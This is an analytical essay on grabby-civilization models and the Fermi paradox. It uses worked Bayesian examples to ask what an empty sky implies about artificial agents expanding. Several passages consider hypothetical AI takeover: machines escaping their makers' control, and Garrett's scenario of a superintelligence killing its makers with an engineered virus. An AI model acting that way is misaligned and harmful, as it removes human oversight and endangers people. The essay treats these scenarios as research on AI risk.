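Hanson and colleagues developed the model to explain why humans appeared so early. Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so with n = 6 most advanced life should appear late, on planets that have had far more time than ours. They calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today unless n is below 3 and no habitable planet lasts more than 50 billion years. Once grabby civilizations had filled the universe, no more civilizations could begin in empty space as ours did, so any that did begin there would have to be early.

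Their estimates of the three numbers imply that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Expanding civilizations could occupy half the universe without our noticing, because a fast-moving frontier arrives soon after the first light from it. Suppose a civilization starts expanding a billion light-years away at half the speed of light. Its light reaches us after a billion years and its frontier after two billion, so we have a billion years to see it coming. At 99% of the speed of light, we have only ten million. The last column of the table shows how many of the places its light has reached are still outside its territory. For simplicity, I have ignored the expansion of the universe.

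| Speed of the frontier, as a share of the speed of light | Warning at a distance of a billion light-years | Share of the lit region still outside its territory |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billion years | 88% |
| 75% | 333 million years | 58% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |

If a civilization expands at 99% of the speed of light and no one like us can arise behind its frontier, very few places ever contain astronomers who can see it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. Olson likewise concludes that if very fast expansion is easy, present surveys will probably find nothing, even if advanced life has already engineered much of the universe.

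The model applies equally to living beings and machines, because it includes nothing about motives. Hanson and colleagues point out that species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory when it offered useful resources, and that individual motives mostly don't matter to this kind of selection. They accept that any one civilization may have only a tiny chance of becoming grabby, but the few that do could still have a vastly disproportionate effect.

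They also calculate that, if a quiet civilization lasts a million years on average, we can expect even one other to have existed in our galaxy's history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes grabby. For one to be active in the galaxy now, the figure is about one in ten million. So if most capable civilizations expand, we should expect to be alone in the galaxy. We can expect neighbours only if almost none of them ever produces a grabby civilization, whether through its own choices or through a machine that escapes its control.

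### Which values expansion favours

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* applies the same reasoning to what civilizations value. Values that lead to more expansion should be more common among the civilizations that control the most space. For example, an agent that likes spreading for its own sake will probably spread further than one that regards spreading as pollution.

The essay distinguishes selection between civilizations from selection within one. Selection within a civilization could be much stronger, because a large civilization contains many groups that can compete for a very long time. Robin Hanson suggested in 1998 that colonists at the edge of an expanding wave would come to value whatever kept them there. But if a civilization permanently fixes its values early, perhaps by giving them to a powerful AI, only selection between civilizations remains.

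The effect on values may be small, because a civilization that cares about happy lives could settle space first, to avoid falling behind, and pursue its real aims afterwards. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who wanted as many people as possible to lead rich, happy lives might expand nearly as much as agents who wanted only to expand. A commenter added that if good engines let everyone travel near light speed, moderately and extremely grabby civilizations would spread at about the same rate.

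Selection between civilizations is strong against staying at home and fairly weak among those that leave. A civilization that never leaves home gets almost no space, while one whose frontier moves 10% faster than another's fills only about 1.33 (1.1³) times as much space in the same period.

The effect on values is weakest if the instrumental convergence thesis is right about expansion. Civilizations with almost any values would then spread, and the largest would be nearly as varied in their values as civilizations in general. If the thesis is wrong and most values give no reason to spread, only the few civilizations that value expansion directly would spread widely. A visible civilization would be consistent with either possibility.

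Selection may also begin long before a civilization leaves its home planet. One online review describes seven races in which a few competitors nearly always win: between kinds of biochemistry, planets, species, regions of a planet, countries, companies and finally the individuals with the most influence over superintelligent AI. On Earth, that last group might include ten to ten thousand people. If each race eliminated only half the competitors, fewer than 1% would survive all seven. The review concludes that the founders of space-faring civilizations may resemble one another more than people usually assume.

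The review argues for similarity without examining the case against it, and several of its rules come from Earth's history alone. It also concerns the people who build the machines, and if they lose control of what they build, winning all seven races won't pass on their values. Still, a civilization that reached other stars might well have had unusually ambitious and competitive founders, which is another way it would differ from the average.

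### Fast and lasting but hard to see

Critics of the grabby-civilization model have questioned both the argument for it and the assumption that successful civilizations would be conspicuous.

Critics compare the argument from our early date with the Doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end soon because otherwise we would be unusually early among all the humans who ever live. Each argument supports a hypothesis on the grounds that it makes our position less surprising. But if grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers will live later than we do and belong to one of them, which makes our own position surprising. The two calculations start from different assumptions about what we knew before we learned our date, and the critics see no clear way to choose between them.

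The critics also point out that the model combines at least five claims about the civilizations that will dominate the universe. They must be fast, permanent, visible and unwilling to let others arise, and they must appear at a rate that follows a power law. Even if the claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five were true.

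For the searches, the most important claim is that these civilizations would be visible. Selection favours civilizations that spread quickly and last, but may not favour those that enclose stars. Building collectors takes time that a civilization could use to spread, and its probes might get enough fuel from planets, their atmospheres or the thin gas that flows from stars. A civilization may also expect to meet others eventually and want to share space with them peacefully. It would then have reasons to be discreet, because huge structures could make a region useless to others, draw attention to its resources or look hostile.

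Hanson and colleagues can reply that using resources tends to change how a place looks. That seems right for an agent that wants as much energy as it can get, since the light from every star it leaves alone goes unused. Such an agent might pass through quickly and return to build later, but it would have to build at some point. A civilization that spreads out of curiosity or to watch for threats could more plausibly stay inconspicuous. The critics consider their own suggestions highly speculative, but no more so than the reasons for expecting conspicuous engineering.

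They conclude that any confidence about the future of life in the universe is misplaced, because dozens of explanations for the silence remain coherent. The same caution applies to drawing conclusions about AI from the silence, since those conclusions would depend on which explanation is true.

### What kind of sample the sky provides

If the postbiological argument is right, the civilizations old enough to be visible would mostly be artificial agents, and the objection to step 5, that aliens evolved, would be much weaker. Visible civilizations would then be a better sample for questions about AI than they first seemed, but a very mixed one. "Artificial" covers machines that faithfully carry out the wishes of evolved makers, machines that copy the structure of their makers' brains, and machines that arose by accident with goals nobody chose. We don't know how common each kind is, or whether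 any of them learned the way present AI systems do.

Because of selection, we also learn different things from detecting a civilization than from detecting none. The situation is like watching a two-metre wall with an unknown number of people behind it. If a head appears above the wall, we learn that at least one very tall person is there, but almost nothing about everyone else's height. If no head appears, either nobody is there or everybody is shorter than two metres.

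A visible civilization would show that large-scale expansion is possible and that at least one agent chose it. That would be important to learn, but it wouldn't show that most agents would do the same, because we wouldn't see the civilizations that didn't expand, even if they outnumbered the visible one by 9,999 to one. If the visible civilization were a runaway machine, we still wouldn't know how many other species had built machines that behaved well.

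If we see no alien civilizations, that is evidence about every civilization that could have expanded visibly, including the most ambitious ones, and about their machines. A single species might have had several chances to become visible, whether by its own choice, through machines that shared its goals, or through an accident. If thousands of species within range of our telescopes had built superintelligent AI and none had produced visible expansion, Olson's prediction about accidents would be hard to defend. How much an actual absence should count must be calculated from the probabilities, because it depends on how many such species there were and on whether we could have been here to see the fast-expanding ones.

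## How much should an empty sky change our view of artificial agents?

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much an absence should count. We multiply the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The numbers in the example below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose we think it equally likely that there are no civilizations we could have seen or that there are 1,000. Suppose we also think there is a 50% chance that evolved agents converge. If they do, each civilization has a 10% chance of expanding visibly, which allows for many that hide or hold back. If they don't, the chance is 0.01%.

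| Do evolved agents converge? | Civilizations we could have seen | Probability before looking | Chance of an empty sky | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 25% | 100% | 34% |
| Yes | 1,000 | 25% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| No | 0 | 25% | 100% | 34% |
| No | 1,000 | 25% | 90% | 31% |

In the second row, all 1,000 civilizations would have to stay out of sight, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁵. The empty sky all but rules out that row, and its probability shifts to the other three. The probability of convergence falls from 0.5 to about 0.34, and the probability that there was nobody to see rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

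Belief in convergence can't fall much further, because if nobody is out there, the sky is empty whether or not evolved agents converge. If we had begun 99% sure that there was nobody to see, belief in convergence would fall only to about 49.8%. The starting belief in convergence matters too. With even odds on the number of civilizations, silence roughly halves the odds of convergence, so someone who began 95% confident in it would end up at 91%.

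Assuming more civilizations doesn't always make the silence more informative. The next table keeps the even odds that there are no civilizations and changes only the alternative.

| Civilizations, if there are any | Belief in convergence after an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 |

With 100,000 civilizations, we would expect to see about ten even without convergence. We would then conclude from an empty sky that there are no civilizations, and learn nothing about what they would have wanted. An empty sky is most informative about motives when there are enough civilizations for convergence to show but too few for rare exceptions to show.

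### From evolved agents to AI

So far the example concerns evolved agents only. The next step is transfer, which is how far a finding about them should change our belief about artificial agents. Let the chance that AI converges be 0.5 + d if evolved agents do and 0.5 − d if they don't. If p is our belief in convergence among evolved agents, our belief about AI is

p(0.5 + d) + (1 − p)(0.5 − d) = 0.5 + d(2p − 1).

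With p at 0.34 after the silence, this comes to about 0.5 − 0.31d, which is 0.375 when d is 0.4 and 0.47 when d is 0.1. If the expanding agents would be machines of the kind in question, we don't need to transfer anything, and the full drop to 0.34 applies.

One way to judge d is to estimate the probability s that a single cause determines both whether evolved agents converge and whether AI does. If AI is otherwise as likely to converge as not, d is half of s. A d of 0.4 then means being 80% sure that evolved agents and AI would expand or stay home for the same reason, and a d of 0.1 means being 20% sure.

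The best candidates for a shared cause are facts about the world that any agent would face, such as the difficulty of travel between stars and the usefulness of energy. The usefulness of energy counts only if both evolved aliens and artificial agents have goals that more energy would serve.

Anything that shapes the motives of only one kind of agent lowers d, such as the drives that natural selection may have given aliens or the short, limited tasks that developers may choose for AI. Training on human text raises d only to the extent that humans resemble other intelligent species. AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would have a higher d than the systems that companies now train.

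An 80% chance of a shared cause therefore seems hard to justify for present AI systems. It is easier to defend for a future system that reasons well, has an unlimited goal and faces the same distances as everyone else, but only if the aliens also had goals that one star couldn't satisfy.

The formula also assumes that belief about AI starts at 0.5, but someone might think that artificial agents are more likely to expand than evolved ones. If AI converges with probability 0.9 when evolved agents do and 0.7 when they don't, the silence lowers belief about AI from 0.80 to 0.77. The size of the drop depends on the gap between the two conditional probabilities and is about 0.16 times that gap.

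These changes are small. At a d of 0.1, the silence changes our belief about AI as much as a laboratory result that is 1.13 times as likely if AI doesn't converge as it is if AI does. An experiment that could distinguish an agent's drives from its reasoning should provide stronger evidence.

### How likely is it that we are alone?

The example depends heavily on the chance that there were no alien civilizations to see. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) estimates this chance, and begins with a toy case that shows why single best guesses mislead. In the toy case, the probability that a civilization arises around a star is the product of nine factors. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and the product of these guesses is one in a billion. On those guesses, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations,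 and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, multiply them, and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. Sometimes several factors are low together, and then even 100 billion stars aren't enough.

They applied this method to the real Drake equation in two ways. In the first, they drew each factor at random from the values earlier researchers had published. The median result was 100 civilizations in the galaxy, but there was a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

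In the second, they used their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. They were most uncertain about how often life begins. Life may need a rare chemical event in a thin film of the right substances, and nobody knows how rare. They set the median at an optimistic one such event per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilizations in the galaxy was 27 million, and the median was 0.32. The average is high because of a few possibilities in which the galaxy is very crowded, so it is a poor guide to how surprised we should be to find nobody.

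They then updated these figures on several kinds of silence.

| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No sign of galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

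For the fourth row, they assumed a 50% chance that engineering a whole galaxy is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that any given civilization succeeds.

If someone were certain that there are 1,000 civilizations, the silence would reduce their belief in convergence to practically nothing. If they instead thought there was a 38% chance of nobody in the observable universe, and 1,000 civilizations otherwise, their belief would fall to 0.29. With a 52% chance of nobody, it would fall to 0.35. Allowing for uncertainty about life therefore removes most of the silence's force as evidence against convergence, although a good deal remains. The 10% figure from the published estimates would still bring belief in convergence down to 0.10.

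Using the 99.6% from the last row as the example's starting belief would count the silence twice, because that figure already takes it into account. A starting belief of 0.99 would have to come from other evidence, such as laboratory work suggesting that life almost never begins.

The calculation also gives a reason to attribute the silence mostly to biology. When a prediction turns out too high, we should mostly lower our estimates of the factors we were least sure about. In Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's results, the median for the share of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence used. The factor closest to motives is the share of intelligent civilizations that become detectable, which they let vary only between 1% and 100%. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if this factor were radically uncertain. Someone who thinks that nearly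 all civilizations might share a reason to stay home does consider it very uncertain, and should treat the silence as stronger evidence against expansion.

Our searches might also miss every expanding civilization for the same reason. If we give this a 20% probability in the first example, belief in convergence falls to 0.38 rather than 0.34.

### What our own survival adds

The last row of the table relies on a different kind of evidence, namely that nobody has taken over our neighbourhood. If somebody had done so long ago, humans would probably never have evolved to notice. This is another observation selection effect, like that in a telephone survey that asks people whether their phone works, where everyone who answers will say yes. It makes our own survival much weaker evidence than it looks.

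Astronomers on Earth could still exist if someone had rebuilt a galaxy a billion light-years away, so we do learn something from finding such a galaxy untouched. The 66% and 54% in the fourth row are therefore more reliable than the 99.6% and 85% in the fifth.

Very fast expansion weakens even the distant evidence. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin (2018) thinks that any aliens whose light could have reached us are most likely to be AI, and that they might be approaching at close to the speed of light. In the first example, convergence would lead about 100 of the 1,000 civilizations to expand visibly. Given that none has reached us, and assuming their starting places and times are random, we should expect to see about 88 of them if they spread at half the speed of light, about 3 at 99% of the speed of light, and about 0.3 at 99.9%. At 99.9%,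 seeing none lowers belief in convergence only to 0.47, because there is a 74% chance of seeing none even if convergence is true.

Our existence is also weaker evidence than it seems that civilizations are common. The essay *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that an AI that took over the Earth would eventually have visible effects on the cosmos, such as stars suddenly dimming or disappearing. It adds that if our position isn't special, as the Copernican principle holds, whatever can happen here has probably happened in countless other places, yet we see no such effects. But every civilization finds that intelligence arose on its own planet, even if it arises only once in a trillion galaxies, so the principle gives us no reason to think that there are countless other civilizations.

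Philosophers disagree about how to handle such evidence, and the choice can change the result enormously. One rule, called self-indication, gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers like us exist. In the first example, a universe with 1,000 other civilizations contains 1,001 that could ask this question, so the rule multiplies its probability by about a thousand relative to a universe with only us. A populated universe fits the empty sky only if there is no convergence, so belief in convergence falls to about 0.001. Belief about AI falls to about 0.10 if d is 0.4 and to 0.40 if d is 0.1.

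In his 2010 post *Beware future filters*, Robin Hanson, the first author of the grabby-civilization model, took seriously the possibility that something still ahead of us stops civilizations from spreading. He reported on Katja Grace's undergraduate thesis, which argued that all three main ways of reasoning about which observer one is make this more likely.

However, self-indication also makes it very probable that we are simulated, because a powerful civilization could run vast numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. If we are, we may learn little about the universe outside from the sky we see. The figure of 0.001 also depends on the example leaving out civilizations that die before they can expand. If they were included, self-indication would favour universes full of short-lived civilizations, and early deaths are no evidence of what the survivors would have wanted.

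### Does silence count more against hostile AI?

The early online debate *The Fermi paradox as evidence against the likelyhood of unfriendly AI* began with the claim that silence is stronger evidence against hostile AI than against friendly AI. We can test this with the same sort of example, comparing the hypothesis that civilizations usually build hostile AI with the hypothesis that they usually build friendly AI. We assume that each hostile AI expands visibly with probability 0.1 and each friendly one with probability 0.09, because a friendly AI follows a few more rules.

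If we were certain that 1,000 civilizations had existed, the silence would favour the friendly hypothesis by a factor of about 63,000. But both hypotheses would then make an empty sky almost impossible, so we should look for a third. If we allow a 50% chance that there was nobody to see, the probability of silence is almost exactly 50% under both hypotheses, and it no longer favours either.

The claim would be right if friendly AI were far less visible. If only one friendly AI in 10,000 expanded visibly, belief in the hostile hypothesis would fall from 0.5 to 0.34, as in the first example. Friendly AI might be hard to see because it leaves other star systems untouched as nature reserves. But one commenter pointed out that friendly AI nearby would raise the problem of theodicy, the religious question of why a benevolent power allows suffering. Apparently, no machine that cares about beings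 like us and could easily help has done so. This is some evidence against nearby machines that are friendly to us, though not against machines that are friendly only to their makers.

Observation selection can even reverse the claim. Suppose that friendly AI spares inhabited planets and hostile AI doesn't. People could then evolve inside a friendly AI's territory, where they would see engineered stars all around them, but not inside a hostile AI's. If both kinds expand visibly with probability 0.1 and travel at 99.9% of the speed of light, and we again take our own survival as given, the empty sky raises the probability of the hostile hypothesis from 0.5 to about 0.64. The original claim accounted for how far each kind of AI spreads but not for what it leaves alive.

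### AI as the explanation of the silence

Some people have suggested that AI explains why the sky is empty. In 1996 Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into a civilization that visibly spreads. In *Beware future filters*, he starts from more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old. None has produced such a civilization, so the filter must let through fewer than about one star in 10²⁰. If even a tenth of the filter, measured on a logarithmic scale, is still ahead of us, our chance of spreading is less than 1 in 100.

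*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that unfriendly AI (UFAI) that destroys its makers is not the part of the filter still ahead, though it looks like a natural candidate. The argument starts from a remark Hanson made in brackets in another post, and he credits the point to Grace. The filter has to stop visible expansion, but a powerful hostile AI would end its makers' civilization and then use the stars for its own purposes. If such machines had often replaced their makers, we would see what they had built.

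The argument is sound for machines that expand visibly, but it leaves out several cases. An AI with a limited goal could kill its makers and then stop. Hanson makes a similar exception for swarms of tiny self-copying machines that spread slowly. An AI that expanded at almost the speed of light might not be visible to any surviving observers.

The implications for AI risk are also modest. The argument removes one reason for worry, that the silence needs an explanation and hostile AI would be one, but it doesn't make hostile AI less likely than a good outcome. As one commenter in the online debate pointed out, the silence is about as much evidence against interstellar colonization without superintelligence as it is against hostile or beneficial AI.

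The astronomer Michael Garrett nevertheless proposes AI as the filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024). He describes two ways it could end a civilization. Rival groups might hand over military decisions to AI before it is superintelligent, and its speed could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Or a superintelligent AI might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and kill them with something like an engineered virus. Colonies on other planets would offer some protection, but he expects AI to advance much faster than space travel, both on Earth and in other civilizations.

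He concludes that civilizations can communicate for only about 100 to 200 years. He uses optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, 0.1 for the astronomical ones and 0.1 for the biological and technological ones, which makes the number of civilizations in the galaxy about 0.01 times their lifetime in years. That gives one or two at any time, which would explain why radio searches have detected none.

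The lack of expansion is much harder to explain this way. A radio transmitter goes silent when its makers die, but a civilization that had spread could remain visible for billions of years, so we have to count every civilization that ever existed. Garrett's values imply one new civilization per century, or 40 million over the four billion years that Dick allows for intelligence elsewhere in the galaxy. If one in a million had escaped destruction, 40 civilizations would have had the chance to fill the galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord make the same objection to self-destruction in general: it would do little to resolve the paradox even if it happened to 99% of civilizations.

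Garrett's second route also leaves a superintelligent survivor. He says that a postbiological civilization would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy, and he takes the absence of such civilizations as further support for a filter. In his conclusion, the machines perish along with their makers, but he gives no reason why an AI that had just eliminated its makers would die too. Even an AI that later broke down might have launched simple self-copying probes first, as a commenter argued in a reply to Raiden (2016) in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*. The commenter added that if many AIs had failed, at least one would surely have done so.

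Garrett assumes that life and intelligence are fairly common, so he has to explain the silence entirely by civilizations' short lifetimes. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord let all the factors vary, the silence lowered the median lifetime of a civilization by a factor of about two at most, because the rarity of life is a much easier explanation. On their account, the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon destroy ourselves. We may still do so, with or without AI, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from what we know about Earth.

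If Garrett is right, 1,000 civilizations is too many for the example, which should count only those that lived long enough to be able to expand. Ivliev, who disagrees with him about much else, also thinks that civilizations rarely or never develop machines that could maintain themselves away from home. If either is right, our situation matches the rows of the first table in which there is nobody to see.
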